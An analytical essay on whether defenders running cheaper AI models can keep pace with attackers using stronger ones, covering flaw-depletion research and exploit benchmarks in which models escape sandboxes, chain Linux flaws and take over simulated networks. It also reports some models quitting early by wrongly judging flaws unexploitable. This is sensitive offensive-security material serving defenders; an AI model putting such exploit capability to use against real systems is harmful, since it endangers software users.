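Many runs of a weaker model can be a better buy than one run of a stronger model if the lower price makes up for finding flaws less often. Fort estimated that GPT-5.4 nano cost about a hundredth as much per token as Mythos Preview, whose price he had to guess. If a run used the same number of tokens with either model, nano would be the better buy for any flaw it finds more than a hundredth as often as Mythos Preview does. For example, suppose Mythos Preview costs $20 a run and finds a flaw in 1 per cent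 of runs, while nano costs $0.20 a run and finds it in 0.05 per cent. Defenders then need about 20 nano runs, or $4, to match each $20 run. If nano finds the flaw in only 0.005 per cent of runs, they need about 200 runs, or $40.

The cost of checking can easily outweigh this difference. In Hacktron's test, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 nano cost about the same for a 90 per cent chance of finding each flaw, but GPT-5.4 would produce about 150 reports and nano about 1,720. Many of nano's reports would be repeats, which a harness can remove, but if checking the rest costs even a few cents per report, nano becomes the more expensive choice, and a very poor one if a human developer has to read them.

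An attacker with the leading model can also buy more runs. Penligent, another security vendor, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on simulated network attacks, and that Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. Attacking a network is a different task from reading source code, but the result suggests that the strongest model benefits from a bigger budget too. The attacker can also run the defenders' cheap model to look for flaws that its own model tends to miss. Defenders who spend enough to match an attacker now may therefore fall behind if the attacker's budget grows.

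### When repetition closes the margin

The programmer antirez, who created the Redis database, argues that repeated runs of a model eventually exhaust the different lines of thought it can have about a piece of code. After that, the model's intelligence limits what more runs can find. He therefore disagrees with people who compare this contest to proof of work, the method behind Bitcoin, in which computers guess numbers until one meets a condition. Every guess there has some chance of success, so the side with more computing power usually wins. In the search for software flaws, he expects better models and earlier access to them to matter more than computing power.

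His example is the OpenBSD flaw, on which he tried weaker models himself. He says they report the missing check and the sign flip because such things often cause trouble, not because they understand how the two combine. A somewhat stronger model makes fewer such guesses but still doesn't understand the flaw, so it reports nothing. Semgrep's whole-file results fit this account, since Qwen mentioned the faulty OpenBSD function in all eight runs and Opus 4.6 in none.

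Fort's A+ for GPT-OSS-120b is evidence against antirez's argument, but the grade was for one answer to a prompt that included a hint. Running that model many times on the corrected OpenBSD code would help show whether it understands the flaw, because a model that only matches patterns should report the flaw there too. Vidoc Security's three successes with Opus 4.6 are better evidence that a model weaker than Mythos Preview can understand this flaw. They don't refute antirez's general point, since every model may have some flaws it can't understand, and Opus 4.6 may have been good enough for this one.

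A few failed runs don't prove that a model can never find a flaw. A model that misses eight times out of eight could still have a success rate of up to about 31 per cent, and ruling out a rate of one in a thousand would take around 3,000 misses in a row. In the largest of these tests on a single flaw, a model had 18 tries. We also don't know how often Mythos Preview finds the OpenBSD flaw when it reads the right file, so nobody can yet say how many runs of Opus 4.6 equal one run of Mythos Preview.

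For flaws like the one in FreeBSD, running a weaker model many times should close most of the gap with a stronger one. The mistake is visible in one function, cheap models recognise it in a good share of runs, and AddressSanitizer can confirm it. Defenders need a harness that has the model read every file, and enough money to keep up with the attacker's searches. If the weaker model recognises a flaw only rarely, it must also be cheap enough to offset the price of the extra runs.

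Running a weaker model many times can't match a stronger one if the weaker model is unable to connect the steps that make up the flaw, or if the harness never shows it a fact it needs, such as how people deploy the program. A better harness can supply the missing fact. If the model can't connect the steps even with all the facts, the defenders need a different or stronger model. If no test can separate a real flaw from false alarms, more runs may produce the right report among more reports than anyone has time to read.

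## Do the flaws in a program ever run out?

Repeated scanning is worth the money only if it leaves less for an attacker to find. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, all equally easy to find, and an attacker secretly knows about ten of them. If the defenders find and fix 50 flaws, they will fix about five of the attacker's ten. If the program has 100,000 flaws instead, the same 50 fixes will probably miss all ten. Security researchers call flaws sparse in the first case and dense in the second.

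Bruce Schneier asked in 2014 whether flaws in real software are sparse or dense, and Dan Geer took up the question in a speech that year. Geer proposed that the US government buy flaws and publish them, which can only work if flaws are sparse. A Belfer Center paper describes the dense case as a race between attackers and defenders to find flaws scattered at random. If the number of flaws is vast, defenders are unlikely to find each one before an attacker does. In his blog post *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), Schneier agreed with Mozilla that AI scanning favours defenders, provided they can get patches to users quickly.

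### Early attempts to measure depletion

If fixing flaws uses up the supply, people should find fewer of them in any one version of a program as it ages. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for this decline in a public database from May 2003. He followed Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, which had between 39 and 111 recorded flaws each, and found no reliable downward trend in any of them. He then pooled all 1,391 flaws he could date and ignored several biases that exaggerate the decline. Even then, it took about 2.5 years for half of the flaws to come to light, though the paper later gives this figure as 3.5 years.

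Rescorla concluded only that he couldn't rule out a constant rate of discovery, not that the rate is constant. His best-fitting curve for FreeBSD has the rate halving about every two years, but with only 39 flaws, the estimate is so uncertain that the rate may not be falling at all. He also had no measure of how hard people were searching for flaws.

A commentator on the technology blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) went further and took the analysis to mean that the supply of security bugs is "practically inexhaustible". His own rule of thumb was one serious security bug per 3,000 lines of typical commercial code, or thousands in a large product.

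Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), used better data on a single system, OpenBSD. They chose it because its developers had long made security a priority and kept a record of every change to the code, which let the researchers work out when each flaw first appeared. Of the 140 flaws reported over 7.5 years, 87 were already in the earliest version they studied. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, a drop too large to attribute to chance. The supply of old flaws was shrinking slowly, since it took at least 2.6 years for half of them to be reported. Ozment had predicted a faster decline in an earlier analysis.

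Ozment and Schechter then estimated that researchers had found 67.6 per cent of the old flaws, which would leave about 42. This estimate is less reliable than it looks. It comes from a standard model of software failures, the only one of seven that fitted the data acceptably. In the model's usual form, discoveries keep slowing but never stop, so there is no fixed total to take a percentage of. If the fitted rates continued, finding another 87 flaws would take roughly 15 more years of the same searching.

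The count doesn't show whether OpenBSD's flaws were sparse, either. The earliest version had about 10 million lines, so the rule of thumb predicts about 3,400 serious flaws. Either OpenBSD was far cleaner than typical code, or most of its flaws were still undiscovered. Ozment and Schechter also couldn't measure search effort, so some of the drop from 58 to 28 might reflect fewer people looking.

Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox data in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* They found that both programs became more secure with time, although newer developers didn't necessarily write safer code. Yet in 2026, Mythos Preview found 271 flaws in Firefox and several dozen problems in OpenBSD. Some of these may have been in code written after 2020, but the results show that a falling discovery rate can be misleading. A falling rate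 means that the people and tools of the time are running out of flaws they can find, but a better searcher may still find plenty.

### Why each new flaw costs more than the last

Fuzzing is the easiest kind of search to measure. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) tested two popular fuzzers on nearly 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They calculated how the results would change with more machines, assuming that doubling the number of machines doubles the number of inputs produced per minute.

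In one set of tests, adding machines found the same flaws much faster but uncovered few additional ones. Finding the flaws that one machine found in 5 hours 40 minutes would take 512 machines less than a minute. But each doubling of the number of machines added only about the same small number of flaws in the same amount of time. To keep finding new flaws at a steady pace, a defender would have to keep doubling the number of machines.

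This happens because some flaws are far rarer than others, so p in the residual formula varies between flaws. Suppose one flaw turns up once in every 1,000 inputs, the next once in 2,000, the next once in 4,000, and so on. Each doubling of the number of inputs then uncovers roughly one more flaw. Böhme and Falk point out that the number of inputs needed wouldn't grow exponentially if all flaws were equally easy to find.

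This is mostly good news for defenders whose attacker uses the same fuzzer. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google stops finding bugs, switches to 100 times as many machines for a month, and finds and fixes five critical bugs. An attacker would need 100 times that larger number of machines to find another five. With twice that number, the attacker should expect to find about 0.75 bugs, because the hundredfold increase needed to find five is between six and seven doublings. Böhme and Falk put the chance of finding one at about 15 per cent or less, which seems too low given their own numbers.

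But an attacker with a better method can find flaws more easily. Security researchers who discussed the results with Böhme and Falk replied that how hard a flaw is to find isn't fixed. One said that better ways of generating inputs can cut the work by orders of magnitude, for example by using a file format's grammar so that the program doesn't reject most inputs immediately. A model that reasons about code is a much bigger change. A fuzzer can find FFmpeg's slice flaw only by luck, but a model can see in the code that 65,535 has a special meaning and build a frame that triggers the flaw.

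Repeated runs of one model probably find fewer new flaws over time, because some flaws are harder than others for models too, and Cloudflare's single runs found mostly the simpler bugs. But Anthropic's 45 cooperating agents kept finding flaws at a roughly steady rate, so the slowdown may come late when there is a lot of unsearched code. Neither result shows whether the computing needed to find each new flaw grows exponentially, as it does for fuzzers. If it does, an attacker would gain little by outspending defenders who use the same model, but could gain a great deal by using a stronger one.

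### When both sides search harder

AI will let both attackers and defenders search for flaws much more than before. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, conclude that if both sides increase their efforts in the same proportion, attacks that use undiscovered flaws become easier while efforts are low and harder once efforts are high.

They compare this to building a wall along a border. A wall along half the border does little good, because the invader goes round it. Doubling its length closes the gap, so the second half is worth far more than the first. Similarly, an attacker with a small but growing budget benefits from the large areas that the defender hasn't covered. Eventually the defender covers nearly everything, and the attacker has few gaps left.

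The residual formula gives the same pattern. Take a program with 100 flaws, and let each side have a 1 per cent chance of finding any given flaw in one run:

| Runs by each side | Flaws the attacker finds and the defender misses |
|---|---|
| 10 | 8.6 |
| 69 | 25 |
| 200 | 11.6 |
| 500 | 0.7 |

The number of flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has missed peaks when each side has found about half of the flaws. After that, extra runs help the defender more than the attacker. Human researchers were probably still short of this peak, since independent searchers rarely found the same flaws. AI could move widely used programs past it.

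The argument depends on three assumptions, and AI could undermine each of them. First, the defenders' effort has to keep up with the attacker's. A volunteer project may not manage this, even if large companies do. Second, the code has to stay much the same while the defenders cover it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which discusses Garfinkel and Dafoe's work, cites a prediction that AI will produce "a larger number of more complex products to defend". The amount of code would then keep growing while the defenders tried to cover it.

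The third assumption matters most when the models are unequal. More effort can only close the gaps if the defender has some chance of finding every flaw that the attacker can find. In the invented program with 1,000 flaws, giving both sides ten times as many runs shrank the attacker's total supply because it used up flaws that both models could recognise. But it also gave the attacker nearly all of the ten flaws that the defender's model could never find.

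### Are there flaws that only a stronger model can find?

Mozilla thinks such flaws won't be a lasting problem in programs like Firefox. It argues that Firefox has a finite number of defects, which is trivially true of any program of finite length. Its more interesting claim is that Firefox's human-readable design limits how obscure those defects can be. Mozilla says that Mythos Preview can find every kind of flaw that human experts can, and that it hasn't found any that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. If there is a limit to how hard flaws can be to find, and AI has reached it, an even stronger model would have nothing new to look for.

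The evidence for a ceiling is weaker than the evidence that Mythos Preview is good. A clear explanation of a flaw makes it easy to overestimate how findable the flaw was, and we can't infer much about the flaws Mythos Preview missed from the ones it found. Even if an expert could understand a flaw, they might need years to find it. An attacker only needs a model that is quicker than the defenders' models.

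AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* also accepts that the number of flaws is finite, but claims that we are nowhere near running out. It argues that each improvement in AI makes a new set of flaws discoverable, and points to OpenSSL, where new flaws are still being found after ten years of continuous automated testing. AISLE sells flaw-finding, so it has an interest in believing that the work will never end, just as Mozilla has an interest in telling Firefox users that it will. OpenSSL's history shows that one method can keep finding flaws for a long time, but not that each new method will find as many as the last.

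Mozilla concedes that flaws in AI-written code could become more complex as fast as AI gets better at finding them, or faster, and it wants developers to keep browsers and operating systems understandable to humans. The supposed ceiling depends on developers doing this, and companies under pressure to release software quickly may not manage it.

### Scanning again with a better model

We could test these views by scanning a program with one model, fixing the flaws it finds, and scanning again with the next model. If later scans kept finding flaws in old code, that would mean the earlier scans had missed many. If they found flaws only in newly written code, the old code would have few left that models of that strength could find.

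Firefox comes closest to such a test, though Mozilla improved its harness between the February scan with Opus 4.6 and the one with Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's finds included a 15-year-old flaw in the code for an element that labels parts of web forms and a 20-year-old flaw in the code that transforms XML documents. They also included a flaw in the code for tables that fuzzers had missed for years. Triggering it requires a table with more than 65,535 rows and an unusual setting that bypasses the normal limit, after which the row count no longer fits in its 16-bit field.

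So the February scan left old flaws behind. But Mozilla gives exact ages for only two of the twelve reports it published, so we can't tell how many of the 271 were old. Mozilla also wrote that it hadn't yet found all the bugs in Firefox.

The next model may not find another 271 flaws, because the first search with a good harness clears out years of accumulated flaws and leaves later searches only those it missed and any added since. If the next stronger model finds few flaws with the same harness and at least as much effort, that would be good evidence for Mozilla's view, while another few hundred serious flaws in old code would support AISLE's. Firefox is only one program, and repeat scans of curl, OpenSSL, OpenBSD and the Linux kernel should be just as informative, because their developers and earlier testing differ so much.

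Yang and colleagues' experiment compares two models more cleanly, though with only one attempt each and on flaws that somebody had already found. GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that its predecessor missed, equal to 39 per cent of the number the predecessor found, so a single improvement in the model may uncover a substantial number of additional flaws.

### New flaws replace the old ones

Even a program with no old flaws left would soon have new ones. In Ozment and Schechter's data, 53 of the 140 OpenBSD flaws entered the code after the study began. The long-run number of flaws depends on how many each release adds and what share the defenders find.

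Suppose each release adds 20 flaws, and the defenders find half of all the program's flaws before shipping it. The number they miss settles at 20, because the next release brings the total to 40 and they find half of those. If they find 80 per cent, it settles at five. Five may still be too many, but it isn't an endless supply, and the attacker can't count on keeping any of them for long. This assumes all flaws are equally easy to find. Flaws that the defenders' model can never find would accumulate.

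Defenders have an advantage with new flaws because they see the code first. Mozilla plans to have its models check every change as developers add it to Firefox. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the best model caught 78 per cent of the harmful changes in one review, and the top four together caught 91 per cent. Defenders who did as well on real changes would stop most new flaws before any attacker could look for them, but they would probably catch a smaller share of the hardest ones.

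### Removing flaws without finding them

Developers can also remove whole classes of flaws at once, including those that no defender has found. This could matter a great deal against a stronger attacker, because defenders don't need a model that can recognise each flaw.

Memory-safe languages such as Rust are the best-known example. They normally prevent the memory errors that C and C++ allow. Rust rejects some dangerous code before the program runs, and checks during the run that the program doesn't read or write past the end of a table. Programmers can switch off some of these protections in sections marked unsafe, and Rust programs often rely on older C libraries that lack them.

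Mozilla did more than most to develop and adopt Rust, but it says it can't stop everything else to rewrite decades of C++ code. It also says Rust prevents only certain kinds of flaw, though very common ones. One of the Firefox flaws found in 2026 was in the component that turns parts of web pages into machine code so they run faster. A mistaken comparison made it drop a step that prepares a piece of memory for use, so the machine code it produced was unsafe. Rust would probably not have prevented this, because the error was in the browser's logic for generating that code.

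How much a safer language would help also varies between programs. *Categorizing OpenBSD Bugs*, a small personal analysis, found that memory errors caused fewer than half of OpenBSD's security bugs, a much smaller share than Microsoft and Mozilla had reported for their own software. Conduit, where memory errors were not the main worry, still had 265 security flaws. The flaws that remain after a move to Rust, such as logic errors, may also be harder for AI to find and confirm. Models in Yang and colleagues' test were worse at spotting logic errors than memory errors, and AddressSanitizer can't confirm logic errors.

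A change in a program's design can have a similar effect. Firefox is partly written in JavaScript, in which many objects share a common template called a prototype. Researchers had escaped from the browser's sandbox several times by tampering with prototypes in the more privileged part of the program. Mozilla made these prototypes unchangeable by default instead of fixing each case separately. When its engineers later read the logs of their AI searches, they saw many attempts to use the same trick, all of which failed. But protective designs can contain flaws too, and the AI models found a gap in the checks that Firefox uses to isolate code that comes from outside libraries.

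The most thorough way to eliminate flaws is formal proof, in which engineers write an exact description of what a program must do, called a specification, and prove mathematically that the code meets it for every possible input. A commenter on Schneier's post argued that this is the only way to get correct software, because writing faulty code and then hunting for bugs can't produce it. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a flaw. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) considers what such results mean for the cost of finding flaws in practice. It is still possible to prove a particular program correct, and researchers have done so for some small operating system kernels. A browser would be harder to prove correct because it is far larger and changes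 every few weeks.

A proof also shows only that code meets its specification, and the specification can be wrong. A proof could have shown that oauth2-proxy answers "OK" to health checks, and attackers could still have used those answers to get past the login. A proof may assume as well that the processor works as its manual describes. But if the specification is right and the assumptions hold, a stronger model gives the attacker no advantage, because the code has none of the flaws that the proof rules out.

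## Does a model that can find a flaw also know how to exploit it?

In early 2026, the best public AI models were far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked with Opus 4.6, but the model hardly ever wrote a working exploit on its own, whereas Mythos Preview often did. So a stronger model's lead may be much bigger in exploiting flaws than in finding them. How much this helps an attacker depends on what the defenders do with the flaws they find.

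### From a crash to a working attack

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, treat exploit-building as a ladder. For a memory error, the rungs are roughly these:

1. Reach the flaw. The attacker's input has to make the program run the faulty code.
2. Trigger it. The program does something it shouldn't, and usually crashes. Fuzzers can get this far.
3. Control memory. In a crash, the program touches the wrong place more or less by accident. The attacker has to be able to choose the place, and what goes there.
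4. Get past protections. Operating systems load programs at random positions in memory, so an attacker who can write anywhere still doesn't know where to aim. Browsers also confine a web page's data to one region of memory, and the attacker has to reach outside it.
5. Take over. The program runs instructions that the attacker supplied.

The exploit also has to be reliable. An attacker may get only one try at a real target, which may run a slightly different version of the program or have its memory arranged differently.

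Even a reliable exploit may be only one part of an attack, because a single flaw often lets the attacker do just one thing they shouldn't be able to do. In the Linux kernel, for example, a flaw that lets an attacker write to memory is of little use without a second flaw that reveals where things are in memory. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview combined two, three or four Linux flaws to get full control of a machine from an ordinary user's account.

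### Anthropic's comparison of April 2026

Carlini and colleagues first compared the two models on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages. Opus 4.6 made several hundred attempts to exploit them and succeeded twice. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits. In 29 more attempts, it gained control of the processor's registers, which hold the values the processor is working on, but didn't complete the attack.

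If both models made about the same number of attempts, Mythos Preview succeeded about 90 times as often. But the 181 exploits probably target a small number of flaws repeatedly, since Mozilla's first round of fixes for flaws found by Opus 4.6 covered only 22 in the whole browser. The test program also imitated only one Firefox process, without its usual sandbox or the browser's other defences. Against a real user, each exploit would have been only the first step, because the attacker would still have had to get past those defences.

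The second test used about a thousand open-source projects, and here the models had to find the flaws as well. Each model got one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program accepts outside data. Carlini and colleagues graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control of what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the two lowest tiers and one in tier 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 in the two lowest tiers, a handful in tiers 3 and 4, and ten in tier 5, each in a different, fully patched program.

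Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many crashes as Opus 4.6, but it took complete control of ten programs while Opus 4.6 took complete control of none. Fewer than one in fifty of Mythos Preview's crashes led to complete control, though it had only one run at each entry point.

Mythos Preview also failed against some well-defended targets. It found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it hadn't managed to exploit any of them because of the kernel's layers of defence. It did much better when the attacker already had an account on the machine. Carlini and colleagues gave it a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It picked 40 that looked usable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One of the harder exploits took it less than a day and cost under $2,000, while RAND's human exploit developers had needed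 a median of 22 days.

### Tests of exploit-building alone

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reported Anthropic's results on three harder benchmarks. The first was Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. The model receives a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It then has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one use of a tool, to get as far as it can through a series of steps toward a working exploit. A program checks each step, and memory is rearranged between trials so that the exploit can't rely on a lucky guess.

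V8's standard protections were on, including its own sandbox, which walls off a region of memory inside the engine. A model that reaches the top rung controls the process behind one browser tab, and would still have to escape the browser's outer sandbox. Lee and Brumley gave each model three attempts per flaw and counted the best:

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Controlled memory inside the V8 sandbox | Got outside the V8 sandbox | Ran its own code |
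|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 grows at every stage. It triggered 1.4 times as many flaws, controlled memory for 2.7 times as many, and escaped the sandbox with more than ten times as many. Cheng and colleagues give Mythos Preview a top score of 21 flaws because they include successes from a second round, in which the harness prompted models to keep going. When GPT-5.5 used OpenAI's own coding tools, Lee and Brumley counted one flaw for which it ran its own code, while Anthropic counted two.

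The second benchmark, *ExploitGym*, is much larger, with 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The model receives an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into an attack that runs unauthorised code. The main test had standard protections off. The researchers then repeated the successful attacks with the protections on:

| Model | Successes, protections off | Still successful, protections on |
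|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

Mythos Preview succeeded about three times as often as GPT-5.4 with the protections off, and 15 times as often with them on. The second ratio is rough because GPT-5.4 succeeded only three times with the protections on, but as in ExploitBench, each extra obstacle widened the gap between a strong model and a weaker one.

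GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on kernel flaws, exploiting 22 to Mythos Preview's 12, and 8 to 3 with the protections on. The comparison may also favour Mythos Preview slightly. The *ExploitGym* paper mentions that Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions, whereas Cheng and colleagues write that all models had identical prompts. Anthropic ran the tests of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 itself.

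The models often broke in through a different flaw from the one they had been given. *ExploitGym* doesn't count these break-ins as successes, but they made up 69 of Mythos Preview's 226 and 90 of GPT-5.5's 210. In a few cases, the model judged the assigned flaw unusable and looked for another.

The third benchmark, SCONE-bench, uses 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Real attackers had robbed all 12 since the start of 2026. A model gets eight tries at each contract to find the flaw and steal the money in a simulation. Mythos Preview was the only model to rob every contract, and it took a total of $35 million, about $15 million more than the next best model. That gap may exaggerate the difference in skill, because failing on a single rich contract can lower a model's total by millions.

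### Could the weaker models just keep trying?

Repeated runs often help a weaker model recognise a flaw but seem to help less with exploiting one. In a longer version of *ExploitGym*, Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes within half an hour and made almost no progress in the remaining five and a half hours. Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours.

Lee and Brumley argue that the weaker models on ExploitBench lacked the necessary reasoning rather than time, since many of them stopped before using all their turns. A model can also stop because it gives up too easily, but the second round of tests is some evidence against this. When reminded to keep going, GPT-5.5 controlled memory for 22 flaws instead of 13, but it still never ran its own code.

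Neither test tried hundreds of fresh attempts at the same flaw, though, so a very low success rate could pass for zero.

### Models released since

Scores have risen quickly. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that anybody can download. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the most capable American models ran their own code for an average of 20 of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none.

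In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed that the company's newest model, Astra, scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench. Under the benchmark's usual scoring, this would mean Astra used each of the 41 flaws to run its own code. But the flaws and their patches are public, and Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) cautions that a model may have seen material about a public benchmark in training.

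noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reprints a table of scores that includes a newer ExploitBench set, dated June to August 2026. On that set Astra scored only 39.0 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5 per cent. The newer flaws may be harder, or the models may have known less about them beforehand. Either way, the old test had become too easy to show the difference between the two models. There Astra scored 100 per cent to Sol's 78.5, but on the newer flaws it scored more than three times as high.

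In the same table, Astra scores 42.4 per cent on *ExploitGym*, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (30.4), GPT-5.6 Sol (30.3) and Claude Opus 5 (22.0). Mythos Preview's 157 successes in May come to 17.5 per cent, so all four have overtaken it, provided they were tested with the same time limit and protections. Astra may be closer to the maximum than its score suggests, because some of the flaws can't be exploited. The benchmark's creators estimated that 60 to 70 per cent can be, which would put Astra at about two thirds of the highest possible score.

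Tests on real software show a similar jump from one model to the next. OpenAI reports that in its tests on Firefox and Chromium, GPT-5.6 Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit but didn't build a complete attack by itself. In tests led by human experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also found several flaws in an operating system and combined them to give an ordinary account full control. OpenAI gave Astra its Critical rating for cybersecurity because of this work.

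These are OpenAI's own tests, and it isn't clear how much the experts helped. The security company Irregular tested Astra independently on current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports large improvements on its Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, but Astra didn't solve any of the Elite ones.

### From one exploit to a whole network

Breaking into one program is usually an early step in a longer attack. AISI measures the rest with "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish. AISI's *How fast is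 autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for GPT-5.5 and a later version of Mythos Preview, and the joint report on Kimi K3 has the newest figures:

| Model | Average steps completed, of 32 | Full takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | not given |
| Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | not given | 3 of 10 |
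| Mythos Preview, later version | not given | 6 of 10 |
| Most capable American models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The later version of Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated attack, on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that attack before.

The number of full takeovers can rise steeply even when a model improves only slightly at each step. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard and a single failure ends the attack. A model that succeeds at each step with chance s then finishes with chance s^32:

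| Chance of success per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |
| 99% | 72% |

If every step were equally hard, going from 3 takeovers in 10 to 6 in 10 would take an improvement of only about two percentage points per step. But a model that succeeds at 96.3 per cent of steps should complete about 18 steps on average, and Mythos Preview completed 22, so the real attack probably has many easy steps and a few hard ones. With four hard steps, a model would have to improve from 74 to 88 per cent on each to raise its takeover rate from 30 to 60 per cent.

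The advantage shrinks if a model can fail and try again without consequences. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 needs only two or three attempts to match one attempt by a model that succeeds 6 times in 10, and Kimi K3 would need about nine. In AISI's simulation, nobody is watching and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. On a real network, defenders might notice the first failed attempt and lock the attacker out, so a model that usually succeeds on the first try would be much more dangerous than one that needs nine.

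A bigger token budget also helps. At 10 million tokens, Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 steps on average, compared with 16 at 100 million. AISI found no sign of the improvement levelling off within that range. So a weaker model may get further in a network attack by using more tokens, even though extra time did little for Opus 4.6 on *ExploitGym*.

### Fixing a flaw doesn't require exploiting it

Defenders have to find and fix a flaw, but they don't have to exploit it as attackers do. If defenders find the same flaw as the attackers and patch it in time, skill at building exploits doesn't help the attackers. So if the stronger model is better mainly at exploiting flaws, defenders with a weaker model are at less of a disadvantage than the gap in test scores suggests.

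Some evidence suggests that stronger models' lead is mostly in exploiting flaws rather than finding them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), most of which measure exploit-building. Mythos Preview came out about 7 months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead. Epoch AI couldn't tell how much of an advance Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262 per cent above the 2025 average, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to find them. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding.

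The best test of this is curl, because its developers had already searched the code with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview reported just one more real flaw, of low severity, and four false alarms. This is only one program, fairly small and unusually well-checked, but the result is what we would expect if weaker models had already found nearly everything there that Mythos Preview could find.

Defenders are still at a disadvantage if their model is poor at building exploits, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws are that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. Defenders with a weaker model have to spend more human time checking its reports.

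### Flaws that look harmless to a weaker model

The harm is much greater if defenders fix only the flaws they can exploit, because their model might fail to exploit a flaw that the attacker's model can. Starting with the reports that come with a working attack seems sensible, since many projects receive more reports than they can handle.

Suppose a program has 60 flaws that the attacker's model can exploit, and the defenders' model can exploit only 20 of them. Each side finds 90 per cent of the flaws the defenders can exploit and 90 per cent of those they can't. If the defenders fix everything they find, 6 flaws remain and the attacker finds about 5 of them. If they fix only the flaws they can exploit, they fix 18 and the attacker finds about 38 of the remaining 42. Fixing only those flaws therefore leaves the attacker with seven times as many to exploit, even though both sides are equally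 good at finding them.

In *ExploitGym*, Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws, and GPT-5.5 exploited 91 of them. Defenders who relied on GPT-5.5 to decide which flaws were dangerous would have set aside the other 66. With GPT-5.4, they would have set aside at least 103 of the 157. Each model had only one attempt, so a few more would probably have led defenders to treat some of these flaws as urgent.

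A model may also dismiss a flaw after little work. Opus 4.7 did worse on *ExploitGym* than the older Opus 4.6, and spent an average of 14 minutes on a task, compared with 102 for Mythos Preview. The researchers read the records and found that Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had often concluded early that a flaw couldn't be exploited and stopped. Defenders who relied on these conclusions to judge which flaws were safe could have left dangerous ones unfixed.

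Tools and human experts make similar mistakes. A fuzzer had labelled one Linux flaw as an illegal read because its detector reports only the first forbidden access. The flaw also allowed illegal writes, and Mythos Preview used it to take over the machine. In another case, the input that revealed a V8 flaw crashed only the developers' test version and caused a harmless error message in the released version. GPT-5.4 still turned the flaw into an attack on the released version, but the attack worked only with the normal protections switched off.

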